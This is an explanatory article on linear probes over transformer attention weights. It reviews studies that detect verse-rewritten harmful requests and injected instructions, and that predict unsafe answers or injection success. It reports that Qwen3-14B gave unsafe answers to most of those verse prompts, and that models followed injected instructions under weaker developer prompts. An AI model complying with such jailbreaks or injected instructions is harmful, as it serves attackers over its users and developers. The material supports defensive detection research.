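# Linear probes on transformer attention patterns: detecting prompt format and response safety, and reading the coefficients

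## Attention weights, linear probes and the labels they predict

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on numbers taken from inside a neural network to find out whether those numbers carry a given property. The network itself stays frozen during this training. If the probe predicts the property well on held-out examples, which it was not trained on, the property is decodable from those numbers, but the network may never use that information.

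Most probes on language models use the long vectors that a model computes for each word. A smaller body of work uses attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Two studies from 2026 apply such probes to safety. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B about 2,400 harmful requests, half in prose and half rewritten as verse. They then tried to predict from the attention weights whether a prompt was verse and whether the model's answer was safe. In *BASIS* (2026), Qin, Zhu and colleagues worked with prompts in which a third party had planted an instruction. One of their probes predicts whether such an instruction is present, and another predicts whether the model will follow it.

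### How a head computes attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. In a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), attention heads move information between these vectors. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension to keep the results moderate. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores s into weights α:

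αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Each attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by the total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, though its score hasn't changed. Because the weights always sum to 1, the average weight is smaller in a longer prompt.

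Attention heads in real models spread their attention very unevenly. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, an early transformer from Google, on texts of up to 128 tokens. The separator marker occurs twice in each text, so in a 128-token text the two markers together would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, they got more than half.

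In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

Heads work in parallel within a layer, and layers are stacked, so the number of weights grows fast. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all, and Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step every head computes a new set of weights from the newest position back over the text. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded 50 steps, which makes 80,000 sets of weights for a single prompt. Their dataset came to about 600 gigabytes, or about 250 megabytes per prompt. A probe trained on a couple of thousand examples cannot learn much from that many inputs, so both studies first condense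 the weights into attention features, such as the mean weight on punctuation tokens in a group of layers.

Qin and colleagues used far fewer attention weights. They took one set per head, from the last token of the prompt, during prefill (the pass over the prompt that precedes the first output token), so their features are available before the model produces any output. The features in the poetry study come from the first 50 tokens of the answer. A refusal may already have begun by then, in which case "predicting" a safe answer partly means recognising one.

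### Weights, head outputs and the residual stream

Attention weights determine which tokens a head reads from, but not what information it reads from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the remaining steps. The head averages the tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to produce its output vector. The model adds this vector to the residual stream, which at each token position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, also read from the stream and add to it.

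Two heads with identical attention weights can thus write different things into the stream. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. If two tokens have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and value vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 5), the mixture is (0.09, 0.5), and most of it comes from the token with the smaller weight. Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT put heavy weight on separator markers with little effect. From layer 5 onward, small changes in the weights on separators barely changed the model's loss. They speculated that attention to separators serves as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its usual function does not apply.

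A probe can take any of these objects as input, but a result for one may not hold for the others. Attention weights do not directly contain the content that heads move or the output of the feed-forward layers. Some of that information may still affect the weights indirectly, since later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream. A probe on attention weights can therefore give a weak result even when there is a strong signal elsewhere in the same model.

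### Logistic regression

The linear probe in both studies is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a coefficient w, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sum z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). When z = 0, the probability p is one half. Each coefficient is how much the log-odds change when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed.

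As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probe predicts verse from x₁, the share of attention on punctuation, and x₂, the share on figurative language, with b = 0.5, w₁ = −6 and w₂ = 8. For a prompt with x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = 0.10, the log-odds of verse are 0.5 − 1.8 + 0.8 = −0.5, and the probability is 0.38. If x₂ rises to 0.20 and x₁ stays the same, the log-odds rise by 0.8 to 0.3 and the probability rises to 0.57. The odds grow by a factor of e^0.8, about 2.2. The coefficient of 8 is the change in log-odds when x₂ rises by a full unit, from no attention on figurative language to all of it, which no real prompt would produce.

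Turning a probability into a decision requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt counts as prose and the second as verse. Qin and colleagues show that a threshold τ on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of log(τ / (1 − τ)) on the log-odds. At τ = 0.3, the log-odds threshold is −0.85, so the first prompt, with log-odds of −0.5, would also count as verse. Moving the threshold shifts the boundary between the classes but keeps it straight, and the probe is linear because this boundary is straight.

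Training chooses b and the coefficients so that the probabilities fit the labels. The loss for each example is −log p if the label is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. The first prompt above, with p = 0.38, has a loss of 0.97 if it is verse and 0.47 if it is prose. Training minimises the sum of the losses over all examples, usually together with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

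### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. It means little without the class proportions. Of the 1,197 prose prompts in the poetry study, 1,072 led to a safe answer and 125 to an unsafe one, so a classifier that always predicts a safe answer would be right 89.6% of the time. On the verse prompts, with 637 safe answers and 563 unsafe ones, the same classifier would be right 53.1% of the time.

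AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the class proportions. Suppose a probe for unsafe answers gives two unsafe cases scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three safe cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The unsafe case scores higher in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. For the same scores, accuracy is 60% at a threshold of 0.5 and 80% at a threshold of 0.7.

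AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how confident a probe's predictions are. When Qin and colleagues trained a probe on one type of injection and tested it on another, the AUC was 1.000 for every combination. They therefore also reported the loss, which still differed between combinations.

### Three labels

A linear probe can only be as informative as the label it predicts, and safety research uses several labels that are easy to mix up.

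| Label | What it records | When it becomes known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format label | The form of the input | At construction of the dataset | The request is in verse |
| Outcome label | What the model did with the input | After the model has answered | The answer was unsafe |
| Request-harm label | Whether the request itself is harmful | On reading the request | The prompt seeks help with a cyberattack |

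Whether a prompt contains an injected instruction is a format label in this sense, because whoever builds the dataset knows which prompts contain one. To learn whether the instruction succeeded, Qin and colleagues had to let the model answer and check the output against fixed rules for each task. The two labels often differ. In one test on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, a perfect injection detector would have flagged all 500 injected instructions, but 322 of them failed under the most basic of six versions of the developer's own instructions, and all 500 failed under the two strongest versions.

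Outcome labels also contain some error, because they depend on a judgment of what counts as unsafe. In the poetry study, a panel of three language models judged the answers and humans checked the verdicts.

The clearest example of the request-harm label comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts, and they judged each prompt regardless of whether Gemini would have complied. The poetry study cannot test whether attention weights distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because every prompt in its dataset contains a harmful request.

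The labels can also be correlated, so a probe that seems to predict one may be detecting another. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the verse prompts. In the pooled data, verse makes up 81.8% of the unsafe cases and 37.3% of the safe ones. A score of 1 for verse and 0 for prose therefore has an AUC of 0.72 for the outcome, even though it contains no information about the answer. A safety probe trained on the pooled data could reach the same AUC by detecting line breaks.

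Sorokoletova and colleagues avoided this by training one safety probe only on prose and another only on verse. Similarly, Qin and colleagues trained their second probe only on prompts that contain an injection. If the negative examples had included clean prompts, the probe could have lowered its loss by relearning to detect injections.

### Where probing came from

The name goes back to Alain and Bengio, who attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. In the network ResNet-50, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layers that feed it,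 so the information must have become easier for a linear classifier to use. Such a drop should be interpreted with caution, because random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2% in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits.

Three years later, two groups used BERT's attention weights to predict grammatical structure. Clark and colleagues tried to predict, for each word in a sentence, which other word governs it. No single head did this well in general. The best found the right word 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. They then built a probe that adds up all heads' attention weights between two words, in both directions, with a learned coefficient for each weight. Their best-known figure, 77% of words correct, comes from a version in which the coefficients also depend on the words themselves, so it does not measure how well attention weights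 alone predict the governing word.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) trained linear classifiers on attention weights alone. For each pair of tokens, they collected the weights from every head in every layer into one vector. One classifier predicted whether a grammatical relation linked the two tokens, with 85.8% accuracy on balanced classes. Another predicted which of 30 types of relation it was, with 71.9% accuracy. Attention weights suit these tasks well because each weight already belongs to a pair of tokens. Labels such as verse or response safety describe a whole text, so to predict them, the weights need to be summarised first.

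Coenen and colleagues called their method an "attention probe", but the term now often means something else. EleutherAI, an open research group, describes a version that reads the model's hidden states, one vector per token, and combines them into a single prediction for the text. A plain linear probe would average the vectors or take the last one. The newer kind learns a query vector and a value vector, computes a softmax over the tokens from the query, and uses the resulting weights to average what the value vector extracts from each token. This attention is part of the probe, which need not use the attention weights of the model's own heads. Kramár and colleagues report that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The fault they describe is in the probe's softmax and has no bearing on how Gemini's heads distribute their attention.

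## How attention maps are turned into features

For a given text, the weights of one head form an attention map, a table with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. The map grows with the text, but logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every example. The attention weights must therefore be summarized at a fixed length, and the choice of summary limits which differences between prompts the probe can detect. Sorokoletova and colleagues merged the heads in each layer but kept separate features for the different kinds of words that receive attention. Qin and colleagues reduced each head's attention to a single number.

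### The 72 features of the poetry study

For a 200-token prompt, the 80,000 sets of weights recorded over 50 steps contain 16 million weights on the prompt alone. Sorokoletova and colleagues first merge the 40 heads of each layer by keeping only the largest weight across heads for each prompt token.

Suppose one head spreads its attention over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Merging them by taking the maximum for each token gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, which sums to 1.6 and matches neither head. The merged row no longer shows which head a weight came from or how many heads shared it. The maximum can also hide changes. If one head's weight on a token falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while another head's stays at 0.5, the merged weight remains 0.5.

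The next step divides the answer into an early phase of 17 tokens, a middle phase of 17 and a late phase of 16. Averaging within each phase removes the order of its tokens, so the features cannot show whether attention shifted at the second token or the tenth.

Sorokoletova and colleagues derived the layer groups from a separate set of 20 verse-prose pairs. They correlated the attention profiles of each pair of layers, converted the correlations into distances and applied Ward clustering. This method starts with each layer as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. After inspecting the result, they chose four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 4, layers 5 and 6, and layers 7 to 39. The grouping was consistent across verse and prose.

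The last group holds 33 of the 40 layers, so a change confined to one of those layers moves the group average by only 1/33 of its size. This averaging may make outcomes harder to predict. Qin and colleagues mapped the heads that help predict a successful injection in the model Mistral-Nemo and found most of them in the middle and deep layers, which a grouping like this one would largely average together.

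Finally, the prompt tokens fall into six groups.

| Token group | What it covers | How tokens get the label |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative | Metaphor and other non-literal language | Language-model judge |
| Harmful payload | Passages that tell the model to produce something harmful | Language-model judge |
| Technical | Specialist terms from science, medicine or engineering | Language-model judge |
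| Setup | Text that is neither figurative nor harmful payload | Rule |
| Function word | Articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns, auxiliary verbs | Rule |
| Punctuation | Punctuation marks and line breaks | Rule |

Sorokoletova and colleagues refined the judges on the same 20 pairs until the labels fully agreed with human annotations. The features overlap because a token counts in every group it belongs to. For instance, a technical term inside a harmful request contributes to at least two features.

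Each group's feature is the mean attention weight on its tokens. Sorokoletova and colleagues chose the mean to control for group size, because the verse prompts are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones. Length remains a possible confound, because the average weight is smaller in a longer prompt. Empty groups are another, because they have no mean. The mean also hides how attention varies within a group. Ten tokens with a weight of 0.02 each have the same mean as one token with 0.2 and nine with zero. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregation loses such peaks, and they have not tested how finer or coarser token groups would change the results.

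Three phases, four layer groups and six token groups give 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 features. Some features average over many more merged rows than others. The feature for punctuation in the early phase and layers 7 to 39 combines 561 rows (17 steps × 33 layers), while the same feature for layer 0 combines 17.

All 72 features describe attention to the prompt and exclude attention to the words the model has already written.

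### Ratios for separate heads

The balance between the given text and the model's own words is the basis of an earlier detector. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to find passages in which a model departs from a document it has been asked to summarise or answer questions about. For each head and each generated token, they computed the lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = mean weight on context tokens / (mean weight on context tokens + mean weight on generated tokens)

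Logistic regression was trained on each head's average ratio over a passage. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each passage has 1,024 features.

The lookback ratio is the mean attention weight on the context tokens divided by the sum of that mean and the mean weight on the generated tokens. Sorokoletova and colleagues describe it as a share of attention, but the two can be very different. Suppose the context is a 900-token document that receives 60% of a head's attention, and ten generated tokens receive the other 40%. The document's share is 0.6, but its mean weight is only 0.00067, compared with 0.04 for the generated tokens, so the lookback ratio is 0.016.

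A probe trained on these ratios for question answering, with passages marked in advance, had an AUC of 0.912 on held-out questions and 0.853 on summaries. A classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28 had AUCs of 0.914 and 0.836. With fixed windows of eight tokens, the hidden-state classifier was much better on question answering (0.973 against 0.871) but worse on summaries (0.577 against 0.661). The ratios discard information that helps on the training task, but in this comparison some of that information did not carry over to summaries.

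Qin and colleagues use a true share. From the attention of the last prompt token, they add up each head's weights on the developer's instructions (S_ins), on the data to be processed (S_data) and on structural tokens such as role markers. The attention competition ratio is:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

The ratio is near 1 when the head attends mostly to the instructions and near 0 when it attends mostly to the data. A tiny constant added to the denominator keeps it from being zero. To compute the ratio, the developer has to know which tokens are instructions and which are data, and usually does because they assemble the prompt.

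Because the ratio leaves out structural tokens, heads that barely attend to instructions or data can produce large swings in the feature. A head with 98% of its attention on structural tokens, 1.5% on instructions and 0.5% on data has a ratio of 0.75, the same as a head with 75% on instructions and 25% on data. If half a percentage point of attention moves from instructions to data, the first head's ratio drops to 0.5 and the second head's to 0.745.

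### Sum, mean and maximum on one row

The two ratios differ in how they pool the weights of a group. As an example with invented numbers, take a prompt with one structural token, two instruction tokens and five data tokens:

- structural: 0.30
- instructions: 0.20, 0.10
- data: 0.25, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03

The competition ratio is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43. Using means (as in the lookback ratio) or maxima instead of sums gives different results for the same row.

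| Pooling | Instructions | Data | Instructions / (instructions + data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

This head's total attention is higher on the data than on the instructions. Its mean attention per token is higher on the instructions, because there are fewer instruction tokens. The maximum is also higher on the data, but it depends on a single token and would be the same if the other four data tokens had no weight.

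The sum, maximum and mean also respond differently to length. When attention is concentrated, the mean is sensitive to the number of tokens. If the data contained five more tokens with almost no weight, the sum and the maximum would stay the same, but the mean would halve to 0.04 and the mean-based ratio would rise to 0.79. The sum is sensitive to token count when attention is spread out. If the head attended evenly to all tokens, the competition ratio would equal the instructions' share of the instruction and data tokens, here 2/7 or 0.29, while the mean-based ratio would always be 0.5.

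In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) sum each head's attention weights on a source passage to detect answers that the passage does not support. They consider it an advantage that these weights do not add up to 1, because the total can then differ between examples. For their other summaries, they append the remainder as an extra entry so that the entries sum to 1, which affects how a probe's coefficients can be read.

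Direct comparisons of pooling rules have produced mixed results. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured how widely each head spreads its attention at each token and then pooled over tokens. The mean was best or tied for best in all six combinations of model and dataset. The maximum came within 0.02 AUC of the mean in five of them, but on medical questions with Qwen3-8B it reached only 0.87, against 0.95 for the mean. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points on average. The results may differ because the second study pooled features that a network had learned for the task. Training can make a high value of such a feature meaningful even if it occurs at only one token, whereas a single extreme attention weight may have nothing to do with the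 label. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Six formulas for the same split

Qin and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the exact formula. Using Qwen3-8B on reading comprehension, they trained both probes with six versions of the features. All six detected injections perfectly. For predicting whether an injection succeeds, the AUCs were:

- S_ins and S_data as two separate features: 0.947
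- S_ins alone: 0.948
- S_ins − S_data: 0.948
- S_data alone: 0.949
- S_ins / (S_ins + S_data): 0.949
- log(S_ins / S_data): 0.953

The full defence, which combines both probes, also behaved almost identically with each formula, unnecessarily rejecting between 14.0% and 14.4% of the prompts whose injection would have failed. The log-ratio had a slightly higher AUC but did no better here, with a rate of 14.2% against 14.0% for the competition ratio. Qin and colleagues conclude that the probes exploit the split of attention between instructions and data, and that the exact formula matters little.

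Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics. Suppose a head always puts 0.3 of its attention on structural tokens. S_data is then 0.7 − S_ins, the difference is 2 × S_ins − 0.7, and the ratio is S_ins / 0.7. These are all linear functions of S_ins, so logistic regression can compensate for swapping one for another by adjusting a coefficient and the constant. Only the log-ratio is nonlinear. In real prompts the structural share varies, so the formulas are not fully interchangeable, but they should perform almost equally well if it varies little.

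The result also casts some doubt on the idea of competition, because S_data alone, which measures attention to the data without comparing it to anything, predicted success as well as the ratio did. All six versions use sums from the same token and keep every head separate, so the near-tie doesn't show whether a probe would still work if heads were merged or sums were replaced with means. The result comes from one model and one task, without error bars, so the 0.004 gap between the log-ratio and the competition ratio may well be noise.

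### Measuring the spread of attention

Ratios describe where a head's attention goes. Ostmeier and colleagues instead measure how widely it is spread, and use this to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. Their measure is based on the 2-Rényi entropy of a row of attention weights p:

H₂ = −log Σᵢ pᵢ²

The feature is 1 − exp(−H₂), which simplifies to 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ². It is the probability that two random draws, weighted by attention, pick different tokens. For the example row above, the squared weights sum to 0.21, so the feature is 0.79. The feature is 0 when a head puts all its attention on one token and 0.875 when it spreads its attention evenly over eight. The maximum for n tokens is 1 − 1/n, so this measure also depends on length, though only slightly in long texts. Ostmeier and colleagues average it over the tokens of a section, such as the answer, to get one feature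 per head.

They chose this quantity because it also measures how easily training could still change a head's attention. A token's weight pᵢ changes with its score at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and these rates sum to 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² over all tokens. They hypothesize that diffuse attention indicates associations that training has not settled, and hence a less reliable answer. They tested the link on five checkpoints of the small model OLMo-2-1B. On examples the model had just learned, the measure fell below that of the control group at every transition, but the pooled effect was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's performance supports the feature more strongly. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe had an average AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.818 for lookback ratios and 0.868 for hidden states.

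A single number per head always leaves something out. The entropy feature stays the same if a head moves all its attention from the instructions to the data, as long as the weights have the same sizes. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, computes four statistics per head from the whole attention map, where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j and n is the number of tokens:

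- mean entropy of the rows: −(1/n) Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ
- mean weight of a token on itself: (1/n) Σᵢ Pᵢᵢ
- mean of the largest weight in each row: (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ
- asymmetry: (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ|

BERT has 144 heads, so this gives 576 features. AlMarri used them to predict whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and compared them with 1,440 features from a topological analysis of the same maps. The simple statistics scored higher. Their predictions had a correlation with the labels of 0.639, against 0.585 for the topological features, on familiar types of sentences, and 0.508 against 0.438 on new ones. The interval for the second difference just includes zero, and the individual predictions behind these scores no longer exist, so the comparison mainly shows that the topological features had no demonstrable advantage.

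AlMarri also proves that the topological features encode sentence length, although none was designed to measure it. They include the sum and the mean of the same list of values, and dividing the sum by the mean gives the number of values. A linear probe cannot compute this quotient, but a nonlinear classifier might.

The asymmetry statistic suits BERT, in which tokens attend in both directions. In a model that generates text, a token never attends to later ones, so for any two different tokens at least one of Pᵢⱼ and Pⱼᵢ is zero. The formula then reduces to 2(1 − d)/n, where d is the mean weight of a token on itself, so the only information it adds to the second statistic is the length of the text.

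### Merging heads or keeping them apart

Ostmeier and colleagues' data suggest how much information merging heads can discard. Averaging the entropy feature over all heads gives one number per answer, which predicts correctness without any training. A probe on the separate heads had an AUC 0.141 higher than the average when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but only 0.001 higher when they came from different datasets. The average was also unreliable across models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its mean AUC over five datasets was 0.536, barely above chance, while probes on the separate heads of the same model had AUCs from 0.739 to 0.879 on the three datasets used for training.

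How much a summary loses depends on how the signal is distributed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) describes a signal that peaks in the middle layers and is spread over many heads, so removing individual heads had little effect. Averaging over heads could preserve much of such a signal. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) raise the concern that an existing method, which picks one head per layer, may miss useful signals in the others, and they test an average over all heads instead. The poetry study takes the maximum over heads, which differs from both methods because a different head can supply the value at each token.

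A probe that treats each head as a separate feature can't be transferred directly to another model. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, computed lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios of heads in matching positions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in one model and close to zero in the other. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because reordering them along with the matching parts of the output matrix doesn't change what the layer computes. Chuang and colleagues used a regression to map the 1,600 heads of LLaMA-2-13B onto the 1,024 of the 7B model. On question answering, a probe transferred this way had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained directly on the larger model.

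Keeping heads separate also increases the number of features. Head 5 in one layer has no particular relation to head 5 in the next, so averaging each head over layers makes little sense. For Qwen3-14B, keeping all 1,600 heads along with the poetry study's three phases and six token groups would require 1,600 × 3 × 6 = 28,800 features for 2,397 prompts. Qin and colleagues use 1,152 features for Qwen3-8B by taking a single token's attention and one ratio per head. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest features for individual heads as a possible next step. Until someone tries them on the poetry data, a weak result from the 72 merged features does not rule out a stronger signal in particular heads.

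## Held-out accuracy for format and for safety

The 72 attention features in the poetry study predict almost perfectly whether a prompt is verse or prose, but they are much worse at predicting whether the model's answer is safe. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer from this gap that the computation behind safe and unsafe answers lies largely outside attention. However, attention weights predict outcomes far better in the injection study, which casts doubt on that inference.

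### Prompts, answers and verdicts

The 1,197 prose prompts come from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests from the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, generated the 1,200 verse versions. Because all the verse came from one model, a probe that separates verse from prose may be detecting DeepSeek-R1's style as well as features of verse in general.

Qwen3-14B answered every prompt with its reasoning mode off and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. Each prompt therefore gets a single label, safe or unsafe, even if the model would refuse it half the time under random sampling.

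The three judges were the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and humans checked every output. Sorokoletova and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed, but they publish neither the result nor the number of verdicts that humans changed. DeepSeek-R1 also judged answers to verse it had written. This could have biased its verdicts, though the other judges and the human check should limit the effect.

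Unsafe answers were far more common for verse (46.9%) than for prose (10.4%). The gap was much smaller in the 20 prose-verse pairs that Sorokoletova and colleagues used to set up their features, where they manually labelled six answers to prose and seven to verse as unsafe. Twenty pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the effect of verse may depend a good deal on which requests are used.

### Linear scores and their baselines

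Sorokoletova and colleagues trained one format probe on all the prompts and a separate safety probe for each format. The scores below are averages over several train/test splits. The baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Label | Test material | Baseline | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | All prompts | 0.501 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe | Prose, equal classes | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.709 |
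| Safe or unsafe | Verse | 0.531 | 0.658 | 0.722 |

The format probe, with an accuracy of 0.985, makes about 36 mistakes in 2,397 prompts. On verse, the safety probe makes about 410 mistakes in 1,200, compared with 563 for a classifier that labels every answer safe. The safety probe makes about a quarter fewer mistakes than that baseline, while the format probe makes 97% fewer than its baseline. Two nonlinear classifiers did about as well as the linear probe on all three tasks.

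The prose baseline is 0.5 because Sorokoletova and colleagues balanced the classes. They repeatedly drew 122 safe answers at random and combined them with 122 unsafe ones. They count 125 unsafe prose answers in total and do not explain the difference. Without balancing, the baseline would be 0.896, well above the probe's accuracy.

Balancing the classes makes the score easier to interpret, but the score doesn't show how the probe would perform at the natural rate of unsafe answers. If the probe classified 67.3% of each class correctly, it would flag about 84 of the 125 unsafe prose answers and about 351 of the 1,072 safe ones. Only 19% of the flagged answers would be unsafe, compared with 10.4% if answers were flagged at random. That is too low for a practical warning system.

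Of the two safety probes, the verse probe has lower accuracy but slightly higher AUC, so the scores don't show that safety is easier to predict in one format than in the other.

Format also separates more clearly than safety when the features are plotted. Sorokoletova and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, and plotted the first three, which account for 79.4% of the variance. Verse forms a compact cluster, prose spreads over a much larger region that partly overlaps it, and safe and unsafe answers overlap heavily. But principal component analysis ignores the labels, so the plot can miss a direction that helps to separate safe from unsafe answers if it contributes little to the total variance. The safety probes' AUCs of about 0.7 show that the features do contain some signal about safety.

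### AUC as a distance between classes

The difference between 0.997 and 0.7 is easier to grasp as a distance. Assume that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation, and let d be the gap between the two means in standard deviations. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

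AUC = Φ(d / √2), so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For format, Φ⁻¹(0.997) is 2.75 and d is about 3.9, so the score distributions of the two classes barely overlap. For safety, d is 0.78 on prose and 0.83 on verse. When d is 0.8, an average unsafe answer scores higher than 79% of safe answers, so the distributions overlap heavily.

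The reported accuracies are a check on the assumption. With classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy should be Φ(d/2). This gives 0.974 for format, 0.65 for safety on prose and 0.66 for safety on verse, close to the reported 0.985, 0.673 and 0.658. The distance of 3.9 for format is still rough, because it changes a lot with small changes in an AUC near 1. An AUC of 0.995 would give 3.6, and 0.999 would give 4.4.

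The high format score shows that verse and prose prompts lead to different attention patterns while Qwen3-14B is answering. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the format, but the score alone can't establish this because the verse prompts also differ from the prose ones in length and line breaks, which may affect the features directly.

### Presence and success of injected instructions

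The injection study similarly labels whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. Qin and colleagues tested six models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks: sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. They trained a separate probe for each label in every combination of model and task.

Detection was perfect or nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations. The label is easy to detect even without access to the model's attention, since a separate language model that read only the text had an average AUC of 0.985.

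Success was harder to predict, but the scores were still high. Averaged over the six models, the AUCs were:

- sentiment classification: 0.982
- summarisation: 0.968
- reading comprehension: 0.944
- translation: 0.919

These correspond to distances of about 2.0 to 3.0, compared with 0.8 for response safety in the poetry study. Individual combinations of model and task ranged from 0.851 for Qwen3-32B on translation to 0.995 for the same model on sentiment classification.

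The presence probe's score predicted success with an AUC of only 0.707, so a strong sign that an instruction is present is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it. Qin and colleagues also trained a success probe with clean prompts among its negative examples. This probe could have learned merely to detect injections, but it reached an average AUC of 0.949 on injected prompts alone. Leaving out the clean prompts helped only slightly in this dataset. The probe trained only on injected prompts reached 0.953 and did better in 19 of the 24 combinations.

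### Success within one version of the instructions

These AUCs for success may overstate how well the probe distinguishes one injected prompt from another. The evaluation prompts for each success probe include all six versions of the developer's instructions, labelled L0 to L5, and injections succeed much more often under some versions than others. With Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, 265 of 500 injections succeed under L1 and none under L4 or L5. A probe can therefore get a high pooled AUC by detecting which version a prompt contains.

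The study's error counts can be used to calculate how much this could contribute. Scoring each prompt only by the success rate of its version gives an AUC of 0.85 for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, compared with the probe's 0.986. For Qwen3-32B on translation, it gives 0.77, compared with the probe's 0.851.

The probes' scores vary with the version. Over all 144 combinations of model, task and version, the average predicted probability of success has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual success rate. The features could reflect the version because L4 and L5 repeat the instructions after the data, which probably increases the last token's attention to instructions whether or not an injection would have succeeded.

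Qin and colleagues report no AUC within a single version, but it can be estimated from the errors of their full defence. Its presence probe flags every injection in these two cases, so whether an injected prompt is rejected depends only on the success probe. Under L0 on sentiment classification, the defence rejects 170 of the 178 prompts whose injection succeeds (95.5%) and accepts 87.6% of those whose injection fails. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the threshold lies 1.70 standard deviations below the mean for successful injections and 1.16 above the mean for failed ones. The means are then 2.85 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.98. The other estimates below use the same calculation.

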